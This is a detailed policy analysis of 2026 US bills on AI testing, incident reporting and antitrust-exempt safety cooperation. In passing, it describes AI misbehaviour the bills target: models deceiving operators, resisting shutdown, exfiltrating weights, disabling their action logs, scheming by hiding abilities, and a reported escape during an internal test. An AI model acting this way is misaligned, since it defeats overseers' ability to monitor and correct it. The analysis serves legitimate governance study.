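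The American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced on November 10, 2026, by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would go further. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would give the government 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could proceed if the government missed its deadline. The bill would also require a new review after substantial modifications. S. 5061 does not address updates, which could change a model's abilities soon after the NSA had tested it.

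The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days of access. According to MeriTalk, the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The NSA might also struggle to complete useful tests in 21 days. S. 5061 provides no money for the test-bed and directs the agency to use resources from the same revoked 2023 executive order mentioned in section 704 of S. 4615.

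### What stayed voluntary

Warner's legislation would require testing but leave incident reporting voluntary. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) compares the new reporting system to the one in aviation. S. 5061 would exempt reports from federal and state public-records laws and protect trade secrets in them. NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident.

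The 2026 bill also narrows the definition of an incident. An event would have to "materially" increase a risk, and NIST would publish nonbinding examples of what that means. The definition omits the earlier bill's reference to psychological harm. A chatbot that worsened a user's delusions might still count as a danger to health, but less clearly.

The bill's vulnerability provisions respond to AI systems now finding so many weaknesses in ordinary software that database maintainers may not be able to keep up. NIST would have to plan how to reform its National Vulnerability Database and begin using AI to help describe the entries. Within 90 days, intelligence officials would have to report on whether the increase in discovered weaknesses should affect the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a weakness or keep it secret.

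The intelligence-sharing pilot program closely resembles the one in section 701 of S. 4615, including the ban on setting standards and the civil-liberties provisions. It would cover companies that provide AI services to any federal agency, a larger group than the intelligence and defense suppliers in S. 4615. The NSA could not exclude a company for its political views or choose participants in a way that gave one company a competitive advantage.

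Participants could not be sued for sharing information with the government or one another under this part of the bill. They also would not have to remove customers' personal information before sharing a report, so a company that wrongly suspected a customer of working for a foreign government could share that customer's personal information.

### Warner's case and the objections

Warner mainly argues that the government should test dangerous technology before a crisis. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) reports that, in a speech prepared for July 21, he said the worst national security failures often occur when officials recognize a threat but do nothing until afterward.

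Warner repeated the argument after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Henrys reported in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that Warner had proposed his testing requirement before the disclosure and spoke with OpenAI employees after it. "This is precisely why we need secure testing with government agencies engaged," Warner said. The incident is strong evidence that developers can miss dangerous behavior, but it is weaker support for his bill, because the models escaped during an internal test and the 21-day rule concerns public release.

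In September, Warner told Reuters that talk of human extinction was "over the top." He was more worried that swarms of AI agents might take over a bank, a water system or a hospital. He also criticized a bipartisan Senate proposal for focusing on incident reports, saying that Congress could not wait for an incident before working out a fix. *'I'm not a doomer'*, the Straits Times article that carried the interview, also covered Republicans who wanted the private sector to develop AI with less federal involvement. Other opponents argue that domestic regulation would help China.

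King & Spalding reports that leading AI companies instead want safety standards supervised by an industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers. Few developers or civil-liberties groups appear to have commented on S. 5061, perhaps because it had little chance of passing in 2026.

A developer would have good reason to worry about giving its weights to the NSA, because every additional copy is another target for spies and the bill does not require the agency to delete its copy after testing. The NSA protects secrets better than most companies do, but a developer could still lose its most valuable property through a government leak. Leaks are less of a concern for a developer that publishes its weights, but enforcement is harder because the developer cannot withdraw copies that other people have already downloaded.

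Civil-liberties groups might be more concerned about how the NSA would use the models. The agency would receive the most capable American models three weeks before the public, and the bill does not prohibit it from using them in its own intelligence work. Supporters could reply that the agency can obtain most of these models after release anyway, though ordinary customers usually do not receive the weights, which would let the NSA modify a model in ways the developer would not allow.

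### Status

S. 5061 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), a legislative tracker, listed no cosponsors in August. The 2024 bill had Tillis as a cosponsor. On September 24, Warner and Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would require companies to test new models for safety and security before release. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* also lists Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, as a sponsor.

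Warner planned to seek unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill immediately unless a senator objects. "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing," he told reporters (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). By October 1, a Republican had objected and blocked the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that wider negotiations were also going badly and that senators might not introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

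S. 5061 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Some of its voluntary provisions have a better chance of becoming law, because Congress could still pass the threat-sharing and test-bed sections of S. 4615 without S. 5061.

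## Bills on reporting AI flaws and incidents

S. 5061 would let companies decide whether to tell the government about an AI incident. H.R. 9333, from Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, would also rely on voluntary reports, which would go to NIST. H.R. 9477, from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would make reports to the Commerce Department mandatory. A bipartisan group in both chambers has proposed protecting companies from antitrust suits when they warn one another about AI risks or agree to hold back a model.

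| | H.R. 9333 (Ross) | H.R. 9477 (Moran) | H.R. 9914 / S. 5105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of reports | AI flaws | Seven kinds of dangerous behavior, ability or event | Six kinds of AI security risk |
| Who reports | Anyone who chooses to | Developers that Commerce designates | Companies, to one another; also to the Justice Department before a joint delay |
| Deadline | None | Seven days, or sooner if danger is imminent | Before a joint delay begins |
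| Confidentiality | No provision | Exempt from public-records laws; limits on use by courts and regulators | Notices of joint delays exempt from the federal public-records law |
| Penalty | None | Up to $2 million a day | Loss of the antitrust exemption |
| What the agency may do | Track and publish flaws | Respond to a danger, share the report with other agencies, enforce the reporting rules | Ask a court to stop an unlawful agreement |
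| Introduced | June 18, 2026 | June 25, 2026 | July 23, 2026 |

### Voluntary reports to NIST

Ross began with a more modest bill, H.R. 9720, which she introduced in September 2024 with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) would have had NIST adapt its vulnerability database to AI and convene companies, academics, civil society groups and agencies to consider whether voluntary incident tracking was worth the cost. Despite its title, the bill would not have created a reporting program. NIST would have had three years to report its findings to Congress.

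The bill covered only "substantial" incidents and left the group to define the term. It also made both tasks subject to available funding and gave NIST no new enforcement power. The House Science Committee approved it by voice vote five days after its introduction, and Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) lists no later action. Lawinski's *Congress Advances Bill to Add AI to National Vulnerability Database* (2024) raised funding as a concern.

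H.R. 9333 would require NIST to run a program for reporting, collecting and tracking AI flaws. Ross introduced the bill with Beyer and Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican, and then offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026). NIST would also have to build a national database or adapt an existing one, and could have a university or research institution maintain it.

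The bill defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that allow an AI system to violate an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not involve malice. For example, if a hospital instructs its chatbot never to recommend drug doses and a nurse discovers that it does so when she writes in Spanish, the chatbot has a flaw even if nobody followed the advice. Cases involving implicit policies are harder because a developer and its critics may disagree about what a chatbot was supposed to do. NIST and its outside partners would have to set criteria for which reports belong in the database.

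Incidents would get less attention than flaws. As in the 2024 bill, NIST would only convene people to consider a voluntary process for reporting them and judge whether it would be useful. The database might therefore describe the chatbot's flaw without recording whether any patients took the wrong dose.

The sponsors compare the program to NIST's National Vulnerability Database. According to the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, the aim is to find and disclose flaws before anyone can exploit them. The comparison works well for flaws that outsiders can find by using a product, but less well for behavior that appears only during training or internal testing, which only the developer may see.

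H.R. 9333 requires a report to Congress within three years but sets no deadline for the database. It does not protect companies that report flaws from lawsuits, or their flaw reports from requests under public-records laws. The Freedom of Information Act already exempts confidential business information, but a company's lawyers would have to decide whether that exemption is enough protection.

### Mandatory reports to the Commerce Department

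The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write rules for identifying models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The secretary would then designate those models and their developers. A company that substantially modified someone else's model could also become a covered developer if its changes caused the model to cross the threshold.

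A covered developer would have to report seven kinds of activity:

1. Behavior suggesting that a model is trying to escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown.
2. Theft of model weights, a credible attempt to steal them, or signs that the model itself is trying to send them out.
3. The ability to help carry out cyberattacks that pose serious risks to the country.
4. Evidence that a model can, without prompting, greatly speed up AI research in ways that could seriously affect national security or public safety.
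5. The ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that they could not otherwise make.
6. Near misses, in which only luck or some other outside circumstance prevented serious harm.
7. Anything else involving serious harm that the secretary adds by regulation.

The list includes abilities as well as events, so a developer might have to report a new model because of its test results, before any customer had used it. If Commerce reads the cyber category broadly, it could receive a report on nearly every major new model. The bill would then provide information about where the technology is heading as well as a record of accidents.

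The category on escaping human control has an exception for tests. A developer does not have to report that a model lied in a test designed to tempt it to lie, provided that the model is not in public use and the behavior does not suggest that it would lie in public use. Without the exception, developers would have to report the results of tests that safety researchers want them to run. But the developer would be the first to judge whether the behavior would carry over to public use, and it has a reason to conclude that it would not.

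The near-miss category also excludes requests that a model's safeguards block, because the protection worked. The developer must report as a near miss a case in which a model gives a would-be attacker useful instructions for making a toxin and the attacker fails only because he lacks the skill to follow them.

### What happens after a report

Suppose engineers conclude on March 1 that a model in public use has been turning off the logs that record its actions. The developer would have to report this by March 8, or on a faster schedule set by Commerce if the danger is imminent or continuing. It could file before it has all the facts and send additional reports later. If the report describes an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the secretary would have 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders, including the chairs of six committees.

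For less urgent cases, the bill gives the secretary 30 days to inform the same leaders. But the 30-day rule refers to a paragraph about supplemental reports, which seems to be a drafting mistake. Under a literal reading, Congress might never hear about an initial report that involved no immediate danger.

The bill would exempt developers' reports from federal and state public-records laws. Courts and agencies could not use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. Commerce could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies under the same restrictions. Anyone who learned about the incident independently could still sue over it.

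An agency could also use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a danger. If a report revealed that strangers could take over an AI agent at a power company, for example, Commerce could warn the company and alert CISA. It could not fine the developer for the flaw or, under this bill, order it to withdraw the model. Commerce could issue orders and require "corrective action," such as producing missing records, but only to enforce the reporting rules.

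The exception would matter more if another law gave an official the power to order a halt, as the AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran also sponsors, would do. That official could probably rely on reports filed under H.R. 9477 when deciding whether to act.

A developer that failed to report could be fined up to $2 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a year without reporting could bring fines of up to $730 million. The fine could also be small, because this bill, unlike S. 5061, sets no minimum and would require Commerce to consider factors such as good faith. Commerce would also have to hold a hearing if the developer requested one.

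The penalty could discourage companies from filing late reports. Each report must include the date the developer discovered the activity, and Commerce could use the report to enforce the deadline. If a company's lawyers learned on March 20 that its engineers had known since March 1, the company would have to report evidence of its own violation. The good-faith factor should reduce the fine, but some companies might still prefer not to report. An explicit grace period for companies that come forward would help.

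Rep. Nathaniel Moran argues that the government has no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with increasingly autonomous systems (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). Without a reporting law, it depends on companies volunteering information, on leaks, or on victims noticing the damage.

### Warnings and joint delays among companies

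If a company discovers a trick that defeats its safeguards, its competitors may need a warning as much as the government does, since the same trick may work on their models. But antitrust law restricts what competitors can do together, because companies that coordinate can also raise prices or keep better products off the market. An agreement to delay a new model is especially risky because it would limit what customers can buy.

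The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), S. 5105, would exempt two activities from the antitrust laws. Companies could share information and assistance, including staff and software, to deal with AI security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks. Senators Adam Schiff (D-California) and Jim Banks (R-Indiana) introduced the bill. Representatives Bob Latta (R-Ohio) and George Whitesides (D-California) sponsor the House version, H.R. 9914.

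The six covered risks overlap with Moran's list. They include misuse or theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and loss of human control. The bill also covers self-improving AI that could lead to one of these outcomes, and weaknesses that would let outsiders gain dangerous access. Unlike H.R. 9477, it does not require a company to tell anyone about a risk.

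For example, suppose three companies are about to release models that can break into hospital networks. Each would be willing to wait 60 days while hospitals repair their software, but none wants to wait while the others take its customers. Under the bill, they could agree to wait together after sending the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed delay. They could begin immediately, without the department's approval.

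If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of their purpose was something other than security, which could be difficult. A company whose model was behind schedule would benefit from the extra 60 days, and it could lose the exemption if an executive sent an email celebrating that. The bill expressly rules out price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets, but that clause applies only to information sharing. For joint delays, the purpose test would be the main safeguard.

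The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose. A court could also stop an agreement made in good faith if the Attorney General showed that it would probably increase AI security risks overall. An agreement might do so if it delayed the models that were best at finding and repairing flaws in hospital software.

The Justice Department could use a notice only to decide whether to seek such an order. The restriction protects business secrets, but it would apparently also prevent the department from passing the warning about hospital networks to CISA. The companies could contact CISA themselves, though the bill would not require them to.

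Latta's earlier proposal, the June 2026 *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have given the government more control. It would have required notice to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as well as the Attorney General, and either could have ended the exemption by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts." The July bill dropped the FTC's role and limited the government's grounds for stopping an agreement. It also explicitly covered agreements, while the June text protected only exchanges of information for coordinating a delay.

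The bill would let companies delay together, but no official could make them join a delay or keep them from ending it. One competitor that kept releasing new models could therefore make the delay pointless for the others.

### Whether companies need an antitrust exemption

Supporters have some direct evidence that antitrust concerns discourage cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes congressional testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meserole testified that, because of antitrust concerns, members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation by foreign companies and had not discussed how to counter it. The article was written by people who helped develop the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's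 sponsors.

The article also points out that legal reassurance is slow to get, because the Justice Department and the FTC often take months to review a proposed collaboration in advance. In late 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also says that existing legal protections cover joint slowdowns only partially.

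Current and former antitrust officials from both parties doubt that AI companies need an exemption from antitrust law. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson thought regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging," meaning it would protect leading companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued the law already allows legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, invited AI companies to bring him specific concerns.

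AI companies' support for an antitrust exemption has made critics more suspicious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a narrow waiver in September 2026. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies worried that it would strengthen the largest companies. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

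Supporters and opponents of an antitrust exemption disagree more about joint delays than about information sharing. Just Security acknowledges that existing law presumably permits some sharing of security information. An exemption would still be useful because an official's assurance does not bind private plaintiffs, who can also bring antitrust suits. An exemption would change much more for joint delays. Kanter argued that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products. That is true if each company is willing to delay its own model, but supporters reply that a company under competitive pressure may not be.

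On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether joint slowdowns needed special protection.

### Candor and coverage

A voluntary reporting system encourages candor because companies that choose to report have less reason to play down problems, but it can miss the companies with the most to hide. A mandatory system covers those companies too, though their lawyers may write reports that reveal as little as the law allows.

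Cybersecurity offers evidence that voluntary systems can fail for legal reasons. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said in a statement that properly designed sharing was unlikely to be a problem, but Congress still wrote protections into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Just Security credits that law with greatly improving legal certainty but gives no figures on whether companies shared more afterward.

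That protection has also been hard to maintain. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a long-term renewal of the 2015 law had stalled. The AI draft would extend the law through fiscal 2035.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law requiring reports of cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. H.R. 9477 might avoid some of this trouble because it lists the main kinds of reportable activity itself. But developers would have no duty to report until Commerce decided which models count, and expecting that within 180 days seems optimistic.

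Aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots and mechanics can also report mistakes to a confidential program run by NASA, which removes names from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who promptly report accidental violations to the program, so the agency can learn about small mistakes that people might not otherwise admit.

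Neither AI bill fully follows this example. Like NASA, NIST does not punish anyone, but H.R. 9333 does not guarantee confidentiality. H.R. 9477 protects the contents of reports but has the same department receive them and fine those who report late. Congress could combine the bills by requiring reports of serious incidents and keeping a confidential, voluntary channel for flaws and minor near misses. Congress could also pass both bills, since they do not conflict.

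Supporters of voluntary reporting can argue that it would involve more people. An independent researcher, a hospital or a customer could report a flaw under H.R. 9333, so a developer's silence would not necessarily keep it out of the database. H.R. 9477 would require reports only from designated developers, although they often learn about problems from customers. Hurd also argued that H.R. 9333 would lead people to find vulnerabilities while supporting innovation.

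Moran's bill addresses the candor objection by limiting how the government and courts can use reports. But if a model contributed to someone's death, the victim's family could not use the developer's report in a lawsuit, and might never learn that it existed. Supporters could reply that the family could still obtain the developer's original records, and that without the protection a company might write a much less useful report. This is a strong argument for protecting reports of near misses, where there may be no victim, but a weaker one for incidents that have already caused serious harm, since the law would require a report anyway.

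At least one leading developer, Anthropic, accepts mandatory reporting. It gave members of Congress a draft bill that would require large developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would also override some state reporting laws, which would benefit a company that operates nationwide. H.R. 9477 has no provision overriding state reporting laws, so developers could have to report the same incident to several governments.

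California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, according to *United States*, lawyer Jonathan Tam's survey of frontier AI rules. A federal requirement would therefore not be entirely new for the biggest companies.

### Status

Congress has enacted none of the three proposals. In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed Moran as the only sponsor of H.R. 9477 and showed no amendments. The 2026 bills are in different committees: H.R. 9333 in House Science, H.R. 9477 in House Energy and Commerce, and S. 5105 in Senate Judiciary, as PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) shows. A package combining them would need several committee chairs to cooperate. Some in the next House may be reluctant, since Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

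The antitrust exemption has come closest to becoming part of a bill that might pass. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow version in an early draft of the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but negotiators could still remove it.

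## Bills for federal testing of AI models

Under a testing program, government scientists would examine a model themselves, whereas reporting laws depend on what a developer notices and is willing to describe. S. 2938, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require the largest developers to take part in such a program at the Energy Department. A 2024 bill led by Senator Mitt Romney would have let a Commerce Department office keep a dangerous model off the market. The other testing bills would make participation voluntary.

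### The Energy Department's program

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on September 29, 2025. The bill would require every covered developer to join the Energy Department's Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system above the 10²⁶ threshold for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Taking steps to start a training run is enough to qualify as a covered developer, so the department could begin examining a model months before its developer planned to sell it.

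The words "substantially modifies" could cover organizations the sponsors probably did not have in mind. For example, a hospital group could be a covered developer if it downloaded an openly published model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, then retrained it heavily to read medical records. The group could not hand over the original training data because it never had it. The bill has no exemption for small companies, universities or nonprofits.

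The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it and the resolution became law. An update would therefore face most of the same obstacles as a new bill. Meanwhile, increasingly capable models would probably fall below the threshold. If better algorithms raise effective computing power about threefold each year, as RAND estimated, then two years after enactment a developer could match an earlier model trained at the threshold with a ninth of the computing, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and have no obligations to the department.

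The Energy Department could at any time require a covered developer to supply its model's code, training data, weights and design details, along with the software that runs the model. S. 5061 would also give a federal agency access to weights, but it ties that access to the 21 days before a release.

A developer that failed to participate or hand over materials could not lawfully deploy its system. The bill defines deployment as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, so the ban would also cover publishing a model's weights. The fine of at least $1 million a day applies to refusing materials as well as to unlawful deployment, so a company that refused would owe it even if it kept its model in-house. The bill has no maximum fine, warning period or hearing, and it does not name an official to enforce the penalty.

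### What the department would test for

The program would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident," which the bill defines as an incident involving any of the following:

1. A loss-of-control scenario.
2. A risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist group or other adversary of the government will weaponize the system.
3. A threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure.
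4. A significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets.
5. Scheming, in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its abilities.
6. An attempt at any of these.

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is broader than the phrase suggests. It covers a system that undermines shutdown or changes its safety rules without permission, but also one that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Only the last of the definition's seven parts mentions harm. Read literally, the definition covers a chatbot that writes 120 words when its operator asked for 100. If the department counted such cases, nearly every model would have an incident rate close to 100 percent, and the figure would be useless to Congress. The testers would have to separate trivial disobedience from dangerous disobedience themselves.

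A laboratory can test whether a model will help someone attack a power grid, but the labor-market item is harder to test this way because the effect depends on how many employers buy the model and what they do with it.

These definitions would guide the testing but would not create a duty to report. A developer that lost control of its model in ordinary use would not have to tell the department unless the department asked.

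The tests would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) that the department expects in the real world. Red teams, testers acting as attackers, would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated criminals or spies. Where feasible, the program would also arrange classified assessments by independent outsiders. Each participant would receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures the testers identified. The department would also develop recommended containment protocols and contingency plans, which are the closest S. 2938 comes to a playbook.

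### Why participation is not approval

Under S. 2938, a company may deploy a model if it has joined the testing program and handed over everything the department requested. If the red team discovered four days before a planned release that the model would give a novice usable instructions for making a toxin, the department could describe the danger in its report and recommend a fix, but it could not stop the release. The company could even release the model before testing finished, because the bill sets no minimum review period or passing score.

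The department would have some leverage because it decides what to request, and a company that has not met a request is out of compliance. An official alarmed by early results could keep making requests. The bill limits requests to what is "necessary to carry out the program," so a company could contest a request that served only to delay it. But if the company lost, each day it spent arguing could cost it at least $1 million.

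This leverage would continue after a model's release. A company provides access to its chatbot every day it runs the service, so if it refused a request in July, it would apparently have to stop offering the model or pay the fine. Only a refusal would trigger this choice, so a model that had begun breaking into hospital networks could stay on sale as long as its developer kept answering the department's requests.

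S. 2938 sets a condition for releasing AI models but grants no authority to halt them. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act would fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency shutdown order, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*.

The department would have 90 days to set up the program, but the ban on releasing models without participating has no delayed start date, so developers could be required to join a program that did not exist yet. A court would probably not fine a company for failing to do so, but Congress could avoid the question by starting the ban when the program opens.

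### The plan for permanent oversight

The sponsors designed the program to supply evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight of advanced AI. If the program took its full 90 days to start, the department would have about nine months of testing to draw on.

The recommendation would have to include standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The department would also have to outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and suggest whether Congress should create a new agency or provide more money. It would assess whether the systems it tested could escape human oversight or approach "artificial superintelligence," and propose options for dealing with "scenarios of imminent concern." The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work on its own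 for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that defeat human control. The department would update the recommendation at least once a year.

The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures." Nationalization, meaning government ownership of the companies or their systems, would require Congress to pass another law, as would the hypothetical government laboratory in H.R. 3919.

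The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The duty to participate and the ban on deployment have no end date, but they would have little effect without the program.

### The 2024 bill that could refuse a release

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican about to leave the Senate, introduced S. 5616 on December 19, 2024, with cosponsors Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. The sponsors described it as the first legislation to deal exclusively with extreme national security risks from advanced AI, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan). The bill's findings cited testimony from a 2023 Senate hearing that the government might lack the legal authority to respond to such risks.

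The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. The bill used the same 10²⁶ threshold as S. 2938 but covered a much narrower range of risks. The office could have required companies to test only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, not for scheming or effects on the labor market.

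The review would have worked as follows:

1. Within a year of enactment, the office would design a standard evaluation. It would also set a level of "baseline risk," a measure of how well someone could create one of these threats without the model.
2. The developer would run the evaluation itself and send the results to the office with written notice that it wanted to deploy the model.
3. The under secretary could then open a review, request more materials and decide whether the developer had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs. A review could last up to 90 days.
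4. If the remaining risk to national security was too high, the under secretary could prohibit deployment. The office would have to notify the developer within five days of finishing the review and explain the decision.

The baseline matters because libraries already contain some dangerous information. A model that repeated a textbook's account of how a toxin works would add little risk, but one that corrected a novice's mistakes step by step would add a lot.

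Under the bill's text, the company would test its own model and the office would check the results. A company that wanted quick approval would have a reason to run the evaluation carelessly, although the under secretary could request more materials if the results looked doubtful. Chris MacKenzie's statement for an advocacy group that supported the bill, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, instead said the office would evaluate and test models before deployment.

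The office in the Romney bill could have refused a release, which neither S. 2938 nor S. 5061 would allow. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. Other violations would have carried a civil fine of up to $1 million a day, which is the minimum daily fine under S. 2938. The Attorney General could also have asked a federal court to enforce the law.

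A developer could have contested a refusal, but a final answer might have come about nine months after the office accepted its notice, a long wait when competitors release new models every few months. For example, if the office accepted the notice on June 1, the review could last until late August. The developer could then submit new evidence and ask for another review, which might last until early December. If it lost again, it could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have another 90 days, so the final decision might not come until March.

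S. 5616 went beyond preparedness because the power to keep an existing model off the market is a limited form of halt authority. But a review could begin only when a developer gave notice that it wanted to deploy a model or asked for reconsideration of a refusal. The bill had no procedure for withdrawing a model that became dangerous after passing review. It also would not have stopped a company from using a prohibited model internally, because it defined deployment as providing access outside the company's custody.

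A company might have had to withdraw its model in one situation, if it released the model during the review, for example on the tenth day, and received a refusal on the ninetieth. The bill did not expressly forbid such a release, although the Secretary of Commerce could have set timelines by regulation.

S. 5616 also would have imposed duties unrelated to testing particular models. Companies that sell advanced chips or rent out computing power would have had to check the identities of their foreign customers. Owners of the largest data centers would have had to report the centers' locations. Frontier developers would have had to follow cybersecurity standards set by CISA for protecting model weights. A year later, Congress left the protection of model weights to the NSA's voluntary guidance in section 6601.

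The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when the 118th Congress ended. AGORA lists it as defunct.

### Voluntary testing at the Commerce Department

Most of the later bills would keep testing at the Commerce Department but make it voluntary. FedScoop reports that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. No statute establishes CAISI, so the executive branch could close it without Congress's approval. A statute would make the center harder to abolish and give Congress a regular reason to fund it.

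Senator Todd Young introduced S. 3952 on February 26, 2026, with Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would have NIST establish the center within 90 days and give it 17 functions. The center would assess AI systems using public information and information that companies volunteered. It would also publish a toolkit, much like a playbook, for anticipating, responding to and recovering from cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. Under a rule of construction, the bill gives the center no new enforcement authority.

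Within a year, NIST and the Energy Department would also start a joint seven-year testbed program. It would prioritize finding security vulnerabilities, including by using classified facilities at the national laboratories to examine, for example, whether a model can carry out cyberattacks on its own. Developers could voluntarily submit models, AI agents and robots, and the program would not require anyone to disclose information.

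The bill for the joint program would let only the company and NIST see material that the company marked as confidential. Read literally, this would shut out the Energy Department scientists who were supposed to help run the tests. Congress could fix the clause by adding the national laboratories.

H.R. 9363, whose sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte and Valerie Foushee, is shorter and gives the center more of a security role. Under the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a replacement text dated June 22, the center would sign voluntary agreements with developers for classified or unclassified evaluations. The evaluations would cover risks to national and economic security, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The center would also evaluate systems from foreign adversaries and compare them with American ones. The bill would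 give officials 180 days to define which systems it covers, based on their characteristics and abilities, and sets no computing threshold itself.

The replacement text denies the center's director any "regulatory, rule-making, or enforcement authority." It would also bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information from a company to regulate the related activity. Unlike H.R. 9477, the bill has no exception that lets agencies use the information to respond to a danger. If a developer's files showed that its model could disable a power grid, an official whom another law authorizes to order a halt might not be able to use those files to justify the order.

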